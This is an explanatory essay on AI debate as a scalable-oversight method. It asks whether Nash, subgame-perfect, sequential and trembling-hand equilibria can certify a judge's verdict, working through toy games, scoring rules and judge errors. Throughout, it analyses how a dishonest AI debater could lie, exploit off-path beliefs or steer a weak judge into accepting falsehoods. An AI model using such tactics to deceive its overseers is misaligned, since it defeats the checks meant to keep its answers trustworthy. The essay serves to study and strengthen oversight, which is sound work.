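# Can game-theoretic equilibrium concepts certify a verifier's verdict in AI debate?

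## What is a debate protocol, and what would it mean to certify its verdict?

Debate is a proposed method for getting correct answers out of AI systems that can work out far more than the people who supervise them. Two such systems argue about a question in front of a judge who could not answer it alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Both systems see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and since one debater's win is the other's loss, the game is *zero-sum*. Much of the vocabulary comes from interactive proofs, an older topic in the theory of computation. In that field, a *prover* is a capable party that makes claims, a *verifier* is a judge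 that announces a fixed rule before play and follows it, and the *protocol* is the full set of rules, including any payments at the end. The *verdict* is the answer that the judge accepts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One system writes a change to software that is too large and complex for anyone to review in full each time, and a second system reviews the change for faults. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the value by tracing the function on that input. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, claiming that a library called there behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in production does not match it. A person can settle the dispute by looking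 up the version, having read almost none of the code.

Irving and colleagues show the same narrowing in exact form with the example of counting primes. Alice, the first prover, claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The protocol makes her split the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four is correct, so Bob, the second prover, disputes the three. Alice splits that range into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She then claims that one of 8 and 9 is prime and one of 10 and 11 is prime. Bob disputes the first claim, so Alice has to name the prime, and she names 9. The verifier finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. The verifier has only had to do some addition and one primality test. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there are more than 10³⁰ candidates, but the dispute still ends after 100 halvings,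 provided that Bob can tell each time which half has the false count.

In both examples everyone hears everything, but other protocols depend on keeping the provers apart. Suppose two provers claim that a network of points and edges is *3-colourable*, meaning that each point can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. The verifier picks an edge at random and privately asks the first prover for the colours of its two ends. It then picks one of those ends at random and privately asks the second prover for its colour. It accepts if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover's answer matches the first's for that end. Honest provers settle on a valid colouring beforehand and pass every time.

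If no valid colouring exists, the second prover's answers still define a colouring of the whole network, but at least one edge has the same colour at both ends. With m edges, the verifier picks such an edge with probability at least 1/m. The first prover must then either give the same colour twice or disagree with the second prover about one end, which the verifier checks half the time. The verifier therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 1/(2m) per round, and about 2.2m rounds bring the claim's chance of survival below 1/3. This works even if the provers cooperate, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning, because a second prover that overheard the first could repeat its colour.

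*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) combines the two approaches. It defines debate with *cross-examination*, in which the debaters and the verifier can question independent copies of each debater that cannot communicate. This is easy with a language model, because one can query the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its input.

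### The game behind a protocol

Any protocol of this sort defines a game, and Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, give one small enough to solve by hand. The question is again whether a network is 3-colourable, and the verifier has time to look at only a few entries of any answer. The first prover either says "no" or sends a full colouring. In the second case the verifier shows the colouring to the second prover, who either agrees that it is valid or objects and names an edge whose ends have the same colour. The verifier looks only at that edge. The payments, in dollars, are these:

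| First prover | Second prover | First gets | Second gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| says "no" | has no move | 1 | – |
| sends a valid colouring | agrees | 2 | 1 |
| sends a valid colouring | objects | 2 | 0 |
| sends a false colouring | agrees | 2 | 1 |
| sends a false colouring | objects, naming a bad edge | 0 | 2 |

A *strategy* is a complete plan of play. The second prover's strategy has to cover every colouring the first prover could send, including those it never will. A *strategy profile* is one strategy for each player, and a *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against the other players' strategies.

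We can solve this game by *backward induction*, starting from the last move. The second prover gets more by agreeing with a valid colouring (1 rather than 0) and by objecting to a false one (2 rather than 1). The first prover can foresee this, so if the network is colourable, it sends a valid colouring and gets 2. If the network is not colourable, it says "no" and gets 1, because a false colouring would get it 0. In both cases, the verifier learns whether the network is colourable.

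A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile from which no player gains by deviating alone, but its verdict can still be false. Suppose one payment is changed so that the first prover gets 0 whenever the second objects, whether or not the objection holds up. Then a colourable network has a Nash equilibrium in which the first prover falsely says "no" and the second plans to object to every colouring. The first prover gets 1 and would get 0 by sending a colouring. The second prover's plan doesn't lower its payoff, because it never has to carry the plan out.

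*Subgame perfection* removes it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that forms a game of its own, including parts the players never reach. After a valid colouring, the second prover earns 0 by objecting and 1 by agreeing, so its threat to object is not credible. A situation is *on-path* if it arises with positive probability when everyone follows the profile, and *off-path* otherwise. In this example, whether the verdict is true or false depends entirely on what a prover would do in one off-path situation.

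When the verifier questions provers privately, a prover may not know which moves came before its own. In the earlier test, the first prover answers for an edge before the verifier asks the second prover about one of that edge's endpoints. The second prover knows neither the edge nor the answer. The histories it cannot tell apart form one *information set*, and its *belief* is the probability it gives to each of them. If three edges meet at the point and the verifier draws every edge with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. Subgame perfection rules out little here because a subgame cannot split an information set, and as Chen and colleagues point out, games with hidden moves may have very few proper subgames.

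Bayes' rule works by dividing by the probability of what has happened, and off-path that probability is zero. Go back to the colouring game with its original payments, and suppose that the verifier starts out thinking a given network equally likely to be colourable or not. In equilibrium the first prover either sends a valid colouring or says "no". Now it sends a colouring, and the second prover names an edge with two red ends. Under the equilibrium this has probability 0 if the network is colourable and probability 0 if it is not. The verifier's updated probability that it is colourable is therefore

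(½ × 0) / (½ × 0 + ½ × 0) = 0/0,

and any number from 0 to 1 is compatible with it. Economists meet the same gap in markets. In the model of *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), a receiver who sees a price that no proposer was meant to quote cannot use Bayes' rule to infer what the asset is worth. Sequential equilibrium and trembling-hand perfection, two refinements of Nash equilibrium, fill the gap by imagining that players make vanishingly rare mistakes.

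### Four kinds of certificate

The standard test of a protocol in the theory of interactive proofs has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, usually with probability at least 2/3. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, whatever provers in a stated class do. The exact thresholds matter little as long as there is a gap between them, because repeating the protocol reduces both errors. With the thresholds above, a majority vote over 101 independent runs brings each error below 1 in 250. The choice of class is important because correctness theorems for debate and related protocols differ mainly in which strategies they cover.

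An *all-prover certificate* holds whatever strategies the provers use. The private colouring test and classical interactive proofs both have one. Only soundness can be certified this way, since provers can always keep the verifier from accepting a true claim by refusing to answer. The soundness guarantee covers every message the provers could send, so an unforeseen strategy cannot break it. But the best-known results of this kind need a task with a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras want to verify computations that call on human judgement, which a protocol can consult but not inspect. They turn to competing provers because the main theorems on the power of interactive proofs fail in that setting.

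An *honest-prover certificate* for a debate between competing provers assumes that one prover follows a prescribed strategy and allows the other to do anything. In the 2023 definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, if the claim is true, the prover that defends it honestly convinces the verifier with probability above one half against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing time. If the claim is false, the honest critic keeps the probability of acceptance below one half against every such opponent. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) likewise defines debate by an honest prover that can force the correct outcome against any dishonest strategy.

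*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the honest critic's strategy is easy to state. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some conclusion, and she lists two thirds of them as supportive. If the conclusion lacks a majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob, the critic, picks a paper at random from her list, and the chance that it is a misreported one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. He doesn't need to know how Alice chose which papers to misreport. The two then debate the chosen paper in the same way, until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. Repeating the debate makes up for the small chance of success in each run.

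A *follower certificate* reverses the order of the quantifiers. For every strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a strategy that answers it well, but no single strategy of his need do well against every Alice. Rock-paper-scissors meets this weaker condition, because every choice has a reply that beats it even though no choice beats both of the others. The corresponding solution concept is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds as well as possible. The soundness theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for prover-estimator debate has this form. Their proof constructs Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed first. The theorem also bounds Alice's gains on average over questions, whereas Li and colleagues cover each question separately. They call the follower condition technically much weaker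 than their own, and I can't dispute that, although completeness in the prover-estimator protocol does hold against every Bob.

In some models the verifier is itself a player that learns, and then it matters which player commits first. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) shows that a verifier that ignores the prover can be part of a Nash equilibrium, and that the resulting protocol is not both complete and sound. For example, a verifier that rejects everything never accepts a false claim, but it never accepts a true one either. This problem disappears if the verifier commits first. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves that, under mild assumptions, verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) has a corresponding result for several provers. A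 verifier that commits first has to account for the prover that would best exploit it, which is nearly what soundness requires. When a prover leads, as in prover-estimator debate, a Stackelberg equilibrium does not by itself guarantee completeness and soundness.

The last kind of certificate, the *equilibrium certificate*, covers only profiles that are equilibria of some stated type. Chen and colleagues define correctness this way, requiring that a protocol have an equilibrium of a demanding kind and that the verifier's answer be right with probability 1 under every equilibrium of that kind. Irving and colleagues had a similar hope for debate, that in all Nash equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They made this hope depend on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) mentions an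 earlier model of learning in debate whose designers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

### Right in equilibrium, and right after a surprise

Many results stop at equilibria because Irving and colleagues meant the verdict mainly as a training signal, and on this view the outcome of training is what matters. A model trained to win debates for long enough is supposed to end up giving correct answers, and one can then take its opening answer without holding the debate. Beth Barnes, who has worked on debate, told the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2021 that a single debate would give no particular reason to believe its answer.

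But a judge who reads an actual transcript may be looking at a move that the equilibrium excludes, and the verdict may then be wrong. Suppose the verifier in the colouring game answers "not colourable" whenever an objection holds up. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the verdict is right for every network. If the first prover instead sends a false colouring of a network that does have a valid one, the second prover objects, as its equilibrium strategy requires, and the verifier confirms the bad edge and follows its rule. The verdict is wrong because the objection proved only that one colouring fails.

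An honest-prover certificate would still hold if the prover without a prescribed role deviated like this, but it does not hold if the prescribed prover errs.

In the model of Chen and colleagues, the verifier also has a fixed rule and is not a player, so the off-path beliefs in their equilibrium concept are the provers' beliefs about messages that other provers have sent in private. Conditions on those beliefs help to settle how a prover will act after a surprise, but not what can be inferred from the surprise about the question. In the colouring game, the second prover sees the whole colouring and has unlimited computing power, so it can work out whether another colouring would succeed. The verifier is the one left with an undefined probability, 0/0.

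An equilibrium can even depend on how the judge interprets an unexpected message. In *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), an auditor who knows a quantity sends a message about it to a manager, who then files a report. The proof assumes that the manager's off-path belief is "wishful". He takes any unexpected message to mean the highest value it allows. Given that belief, the auditor gains nothing by deviating, so the equilibrium holds. A verifier with a fixed rule has no beliefs, but whoever wrote the rule had to choose a verdict for the exposed colouring, and Bayes' rule did not determine that choice either.

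## Does the verdict survive a surprise in a public, zero-sum debate?

In the colouring game, both provers could earn money from the same outcome, and a single unexpected message could lead the verifier to a wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues' debate game offers more protection because all messages are public and the game is zero-sum.

### Rounds and quantifiers

Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by the questions it can settle. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. Alone, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. When one debater, Alice, can send H a message x about the question q, she can succeed if any x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). The questions such a judge can settle this way form the class *NP*. A "yes" to one of these questions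 has a short proof that is easy to check, even if the proof is hard to find.

Next, let Bob reply with a message y meant to make H reject. Alice needs an x that works against every reply, so the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further message from Alice adds a "there exists" (∃), and each one from Bob adds a "for all" (∀). If the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and deterministic simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps.

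The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The short proof uses a textbook result to turn the problem into a formula with alternating quantifiers, and the debaters then fill in the variables.

We can play this with three bits. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, and Alice chooses z. The judge accepts if z differs from y and at least one of x and y is 1. Alice can force the judge to accept by choosing x = 1 and then setting z to the opposite of y. Whether she can force acceptance depends on all eight combinations of bits, but the judge reads only one. With 50 bits, the judge still reads only one of more than 10¹⁵ combinations.

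In a game like this, one of the debaters can force a win. Apt and Simon (2022) prove this in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* for every finite game with public moves that ends in a win for one of two players. The proof works back from the end, as in the colouring game. The player to move can force a win if at least one move leads to a position where it can still force a win. Otherwise its opponent can. Since nothing is hidden, every position begins a subgame, and neither debater has to form beliefs about earlier moves.

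### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Backward induction finds some of the equilibria of a debate, but the debaters might be playing a different one. For a zero-sum game, a short proof gives a guarantee that covers every Nash equilibrium.

Write u(a, b) for Alice's payoff when she plays strategy a and Bob plays strategy b, so that Bob's payoff is −u(a, b). Let a* and b* form a Nash equilibrium, and let v be Alice's payoff in it. Bob cannot gain by deviating, so for every strategy b,

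−u(a*, b) ≤ −v, and therefore u(a*, b) ≥ v.

Whatever Bob does, a* gets Alice at least v. Alice cannot gain by deviating either, so for every strategy a,

u(a, b*) ≤ v.

So no strategy can guarantee Alice more than v, because Bob might play b*. The highest payoff she can guarantee is v, the *value* of the game, and it is the same in every Nash equilibrium. Apt and Simon trace the result to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the players randomize, the same steps work with expected payoffs.

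Suppose that Alice is honest and can force a win, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The value of the game is then 1. Any strategy she plays in a Nash equilibrium must get her 1 against everything Bob could do, including claims that he makes with probability zero in that equilibrium. If some claim defeated her strategy, Bob could switch to it and win, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. In the game with three bits, even if Bob's equilibrium strategy is to choose y = 0 every time, Alice's strategy must still include the right answer to y = 1.

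In a public, zero-sum debate, an equilibrium certificate therefore implies an honest-prover certificate. Nash equilibrium is enough to deal with the dishonest side's surprises, without subgame perfection or any other refinement.

The proof doesn't depend on the messages being public, so it also covers debates with simultaneous or hidden moves. But public messages guarantee that one side can force a win. Neither player can do this in rock-paper-scissors, where they move simultaneously.

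### A certified payoff with an uncertified verdict

So far the judge's verdict has been the same thing as the result of the game. If the two come apart, a guarantee about payoffs no longer settles the verdict. Consider a debate in which Alice answers a question and Bob can refute her answer if it is false:

| Alice's answer | Bob's move | Alice gets | Bob gets | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
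| true | has no move | 0 | 0 | a true answer |
| false | refutes it | −1 | 1 | nothing |
| false | says nothing | 0 | 0 | a false answer |

Payments like these would follow from a natural rule that scores an undisputed answer as a draw.

Suppose that Alice is honest and Bob plans never to refute anything. This is a Nash equilibrium. Alice gets 0 and would still get 0 if she lied. Bob gets 0, and changing his plan would make no difference, because Alice never gives him anything to refute. The value of the game is 0, and each player's strategy secures it against every strategy of the other. But if Alice does lie, Bob says nothing and the judge accepts a falsehood, even though both players still get 0, as the value argument guarantees.

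Even if Alice strictly prefers to be honest, an unexpected lie can still usually succeed. If Bob refutes a false answer with probability 1/100, lying lowers Alice's expected payoff by 0.01, so she prefers honesty and the strategies still form a Nash equilibrium. But an unexpected lie would succeed 99 times out of 100. Alice is honest in every Nash equilibrium of this game, because if she lied with any positive probability, Bob's best response would be to refute every lie, and she would then do better to stop. So even a proof that every Nash equilibrium produces a true answer wouldn't establish whether Bob would refute a false one.

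The false "no" in the colouring game also depended on a plan the second prover never had to carry out, and zero-sum payoffs don't rule out such plans. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) gives a zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which one player would pass up a payoff of 5 after an unexpected move by the other.

Subgame perfection rules out the bad profile. Once Alice has lied, Bob faces a subgame in which he gets 1 by refuting her and 0 by staying silent, so he must plan to refute her. Allowing for small mistakes would also rule it out, because if Alice lies with any positive probability, Bob does better by planning to refute her.

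This all depends on Bob strictly gaining from a refutation. If the rules also scored a refuted answer as a draw, every payoff would be 0 and Bob could stay silent in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Apt and Simon show that backward induction, with ties broken in every possible way, produces exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. A result in their tutorial also implies that in a finite zero-sum game with public moves, all of these equilibria give the same payoffs. Their verdicts can still differ, as they do in the all-draw game, so the designer has to choose payoffs that break any ties affecting the verdict.

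For any interesting debate, the designer has to rely on training to find good strategies, because computing a refined equilibrium and giving its strategies to the debaters would take too long. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, lists nine refinements that a computer can find in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games. But the running time is polynomial in the size of the written-out game tree, and a debate of only 50 yes-or-no messages has more than 10¹⁵ possible endings.

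### When the honest side can lose

When judges make random errors or check random samples, the honest debater is not certain to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this case as a zero-sum game in which the first debater's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second debater's is the probability that it does not. The honest debater has a better-than-even chance of winning, and so has the larger expected payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to justify training debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself.

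The value argument still applies, but its guarantee now holds only on average. Suppose the honest debater, Alice, can guarantee herself at most a 90% chance of winning. Bob makes a claim that has probability zero in equilibrium, and the judge then picks one of five parts of the argument at random to examine. Alice's strategy might win for certain on four of the parts and only half the time on the fifth. Her overall chance is (4 × 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9, so Bob has gained nothing and the equilibrium stands. But if the judge picks the fifth part, the verdict is no better than a coin toss. Subgame perfection requires Alice to use a better reply there if she has one, but if she has none, no equilibrium refinement will improve the verdict.

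When the honest debater's chance of winning under optimal play is below 100%, a Nash equilibrium also allows her to waste her opponent's mistakes. Suppose that chance is 90%, and Bob opens with a blunder that gives Alice, the honest debater, a position she could win for certain. The equilibrium requires her to win only 90% of the time from there. If the chance were 100%, she would still have to win with certainty after the blunder.

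The honest debater can also make a mistake, which the value argument assumes won't happen. Suppose Alice mistakenly chooses x = 0 in the game with three bits. Bob chooses y = 0, Alice loses whatever the value of z, and the judge rejects a true formula. Subgame perfection doesn't prevent this, because it requires Bob to play y = 0. It does help if Alice still has a winning position after her mistake, because it requires her to play the rest of the debate well. A Nash equilibrium puts no condition on her play after her own mistake if she could have forced a win from the start.

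An example from Irving and colleagues shows how easily such a slip could happen in ordinary language. In a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice's best reply is that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. If she instead says, "Wait, no…Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. They accept that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. The rule makes sense as a training signal, but someone who relied on this one debate would choose Bali even though their passport wouldn't arrive in time.

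Some winning strategies leave more room for mistakes than others. In a small game that Ganzfried discusses, a player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or go on to a second decision, where the choice is between payoffs of 1 and 0. Both first moves are subgame-perfect, because a perfect player would choose the 1 at the second decision. A player who might choose the 0 by mistake does better to take the 1 immediately. For the same reason, an honest debater that can settle a dispute in either one step or ten should settle it in one, even though both options are subgame-perfect.

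### Scoring each step separately

A slip or a lie early in a debate can also distort the incentives for the rest of it. If only the final result counts, a debater who has lied has no reason to withdraw the lie, because withdrawing it means losing. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight that lowers their expected score but improves their chance of winning. A debater who is behind might look for subtle arguments that could turn the debate, which would be useful, or try to mislead the judge.

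One remedy Irving and colleagues suggest is to give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of it. Suppose Alice is on course for −0.2, and a misleading argument would give her a 10% chance of scoring 1 and a 90% chance of scoring −0.8, an average of −0.62. She would take the gamble if only winning mattered, but under graded scoring she does better to decline it. Another idea is to use a fresh pair of agents at each step, so that the agent arguing at step 7 has no stake in a lie from step 2. The judge would then have to rate individual statements mid-debate, which Irving and colleagues warn may be much harder than judging the whole debate, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

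Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a different scoring system in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. After each turn, the judge assesses the new argument, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater gets 1 point for an argument that seems to defeat the previous one, and the other debater loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The points add up over the debate, which ends when nobody has more to say, or at random after any turn.

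In his example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. This persuades the judge, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This persuades the judge again, and the second system concedes. Both finish on −1, so the game is not zero-sum.

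The reason for the larger penalty lies in the chance that the debate ends before anyone can refute a lie. Call this chance p, and suppose that the opponent refutes every lie if the debate continues. With a penalty of c points, a false but convincing reply earns on average

1 − c(1 − p).

If c is 1, this comes to p, so lying always gains a little. If c is 2, it comes to 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is less than one half. With p at 0.1, a lie gains 0.1 points under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 points under the larger one.

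A debater can't recover past losses by conceding or lying, so one who lied earlier faces the same choice now as one who has always been honest. If both debaters refute lies and concede to honest arguments, honesty is optimal after every history, including those that contain lies. Demski calls this an honest equilibrium, and it is also subgame-perfect when p is below one half. That would be an advantage for a judge reading a transcript that contains an unexpected lie.

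However, the value argument doesn't apply when the payoffs don't sum to zero. As *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) notes, different Nash equilibria of such games can give the players different payoffs, and following a Nash strategy doesn't guarantee any level of performance. Vojtech Kovařík, whose earlier analysis Demski discusses, had already argued that debate needs zero-sum payoffs. He imagines a debater that notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose.

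Demski's scoring has a similar problem if false arguments are easy to find. Suppose that every argument, honest or not, has some reply that would convince the judge, and that p is 0.1. Alice plans to answer every criticism with such a reply, and Bob plans never to criticize. If Bob did criticize her, he would gain 1 point and then lose 2 with probability 0.9, for an average of −0.8, whereas silence gets him 0. Alice has no reason to change her plan either, since any reply she makes earns her a point and Bob doesn't criticize it. This holds after every history, so the profile is subgame-perfect, and it allows Alice to open with a falsehood that Bob never challenges. In the earlier game Bob would have abandoned his plan to stay silent once Alice lied, but here he has good reason to keep to it.

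Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised this case in the discussion under the essay and also doubted that ordinary debate needed the repair. A losing liar may well keep arguing, but it won't necessarily win. If convincing false replies run out before the debate ends, the honest side gets the last word and wins under plain zero-sum scoring. If they never run out, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

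Demski accepted the point and added a note to the essay saying that he had not given much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. He would still rather assume that convincing lies are harder to find during training than that they don't exist. They may well be harder to find, but that would support a claim about how debaters learn, whereas an equilibrium analysis assumes that debaters have already found every useful lie. I therefore think Shah's objection succeeds against using the scoring rule to certify a verdict in equilibrium.

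### The judge's last step

All of these arguments also assume that the judge decides the final step correctly. The PSPACE theorem guarantees this by defining the right answer as the one that follows from H, but a human judge can make mistakes, and skilled debaters will steer the debate towards them.

A single mistake by the judge can make the equilibrium verdict wrong. Suppose the judge in the three-bit game wrongly rejects x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 and gets the other seven combinations right. If Alice chooses x = 1, Bob chooses y = 0, and she loses whichever z she picks, because the judge correctly rejects z = 0 and mistakenly rejects z = 1. If she chooses x = 0, Bob again chooses y = 0 and wins. Bob can therefore force the judge to reject a true formula. The value argument applies to him as it did to Alice, so his equilibrium strategy secures the wrong verdict whatever she does.

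An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how often this might happen with a weak judge. They trained an image classifier to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it reached 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters then took turns choosing the six pixels it would see. One argued for the true digit, and the other had to commit to a false one in advance. Both used a search algorithm to choose their moves. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, averaged over which debater moved first, so debate helped this judge a lot. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%.

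The judge in this experiment was a fixed program and the moves were public, so for each image and order of play, one debater could force a win. Apart from errors in the search, the honest debater's losses are therefore cases where optimal play leads to the wrong verdict. Many involved the digits 8 and 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not rule out an 8 by showing the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

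Human judges have weaknesses of their own. Irving and colleagues worry that people may refuse to give up false beliefs. They also describe a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge might be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, but Irving and colleagues expect this idea to make readers uneasy, and they leave the question to experiments.

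Demski treats the judge as an efficient program with failure states, and he sees the later rounds of debate mainly as a way to correct the judge's errors. In the exchange with Shah, he gave the example of a person who wants the shortest route through a set of cities but approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. A second debater can point out the trick, but this helps only if the judge accepts the explanation. Demski therefore has to assume that every bad argument has some flaw that a debater can explain to the judge.

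Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to get better judgements, including training the judges and taking a majority vote. Voting helps when the judges' errors are independent, as it does with repeated runs of a protocol, but not when all the judges share a false belief.

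## What do sequential equilibrium and trembling-hand perfection say about beliefs after a surprise?

In a public debate, a debater who meets an unexpected move can see what the move was. When the verifier questions provers privately and bases its question to one prover on what another has said, the prover being questioned may be able to tell from the question that the other did something unexpected, but not what it did. This problem does not arise in the private colouring test, because the verifier draws every question at random, so the second prover never gets a question that had probability zero.

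Chen and colleagues have a reason to allow such follow-up questions. Their results show that the main advantage of provers with separate interests is that the verifier can ask them questions that depend on earlier answers. Provers who work as a team may answer some of these falsely to earn more from later ones.

### A surprise with two explanations

Suppose Alice, the first prover, makes one of three claims about a program. Claim *a* is true, and the verifier can check it without help. Claim *b* hides an error in module 1, and claim *c* hides an error in module 2. The verifier doesn't know that *b* and *c* are false, and it has time to check only one module. If Alice claims *b* or *c*, the verifier asks Bob, the second prover, which module to challenge. Bob can tell from the question that Alice made one of these two claims, but not which. He can name a module or decline to. If he names one,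 the verifier checks it, rejects Alice's claim if it finds an error there, and otherwise accepts the claim.

| Alice's claim | Bob's move | Alice gets | Bob gets | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | has no move | 2 | – | accepts a true claim |
| *b* | challenges module 1 | 0 | 1 | rejects a false claim |
| *b* | challenges module 2 | 1 | 0 | accepts a false claim |
| *c* | challenges module 1 | 1 | 0 | accepts a false claim |
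| *c* | challenges module 2 | 0 | 1 | rejects a false claim |
| *b* or *c* | declines | 1 | 0 | accepts a false claim |

Alice earns more from claim *a* than from any other action, so she makes it in every Nash equilibrium, and the verdict is right. Bob's plan doesn't affect his own payoff, because the verifier never asks him anything. The only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection doesn't restrict his plan either, and he could even plan to decline.

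Let p be the probability that Bob gives to *b* once the verifier has asked him. His expected payoff is p from challenging module 1, 1 − p from challenging module 2, and 0 from declining. Since p and 1 − p can't both be below ½, declining is never his best choice. His choice between the two challenges depends only on p, but Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for p.

### Beliefs from vanishing mistakes

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) makes beliefs part of the equilibrium. It defines an *assessment* as a pair (s, μ), where s is a strategy profile and μ gives a belief for every information set, including those that play never reaches under s. An assessment is a *sequential equilibrium* if it is sequentially rational and consistent.

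*Sequentially rational* means that at every information set, the player who moves there cannot raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy from that point on, given its belief about what has happened and assuming everyone else follows s from then on.

*Consistent* means that the beliefs are limits of beliefs that Bayes' rule could have produced. There must be a sequence of profiles s₁, s₂, s₃, … that converges to s, in which the players give every available move a positive probability. Write Pₖ for probabilities under sₖ. Then for every information set h and every history x in h,

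μ(x) = lim Pₖ(x) / Pₖ(h) as k → ∞.

The division always works, because Pₖ(h) is never zero. The verifier's random draws keep their announced probabilities throughout, so only the players make mistakes.

In the two-module game, suppose that Alice mistakenly claims *b* with probability ε and *c* with probability ε². Bayes' rule gives

p = ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which tends to 1 as ε tends to 0. With ε at 0.01, Alice claims *b* once in 100 games and *c* once in 10,000, so Bob's belief in *b* is already about 0.99. Other rates lead to other beliefs:

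| Rate of *b* | Rate of *c* | Limit of p | Bob's best challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 1 | module 1 |
| ε | ε | ½ | either |
| ε | 3ε | ¼ | module 2 |
| ε² | ε | 0 | module 2 |

Every p from 0 to 1 is consistent, so either challenge can be part of a sequential equilibrium. If Bob plans to challenge module 1, the verifier rejects an unexpected *b* but accepts an unexpected *c*. If he plans to challenge module 2, it accepts an unexpected *b*. At p = ½ he may also randomize, and then each false claim has some chance of being accepted. So the verdict is right in every sequential equilibrium of this game, but it isn't reliable after both surprises in any of them.

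A second checker doesn't necessarily help. All the beliefs in an assessment come from the same sequence of mistakes, so the players share one theory of how deviations arise, as van Damme (1991) points out in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*. Suppose Carol gets the same question and the same payments as Bob. With mistake rates of ε and ε², both challenge module 1 and still miss *c*. They can challenge different modules only if p is exactly ½. Some weaker concepts, usually called *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, let players with the same information explain a deviation differently. Bob could then suspect *b* while Carol suspected *c*, and together they would catch either error.

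### Trembling-hand perfection

In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) had already proposed a concept based on mistakes. In his model, players intend to follow their strategies, but at each information set there is a small probability of what van Damme calls "momentary insanity", in which a player might make any available move. Each player takes the others' possible mistakes into account.

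A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of such games as the mistakes vanish. Equivalently, in a game where each player moves once, a profile s is perfect if and only if some sequence of fully mixed profiles converges to s and each player's strategy in s is a best response to every profile in the sequence.

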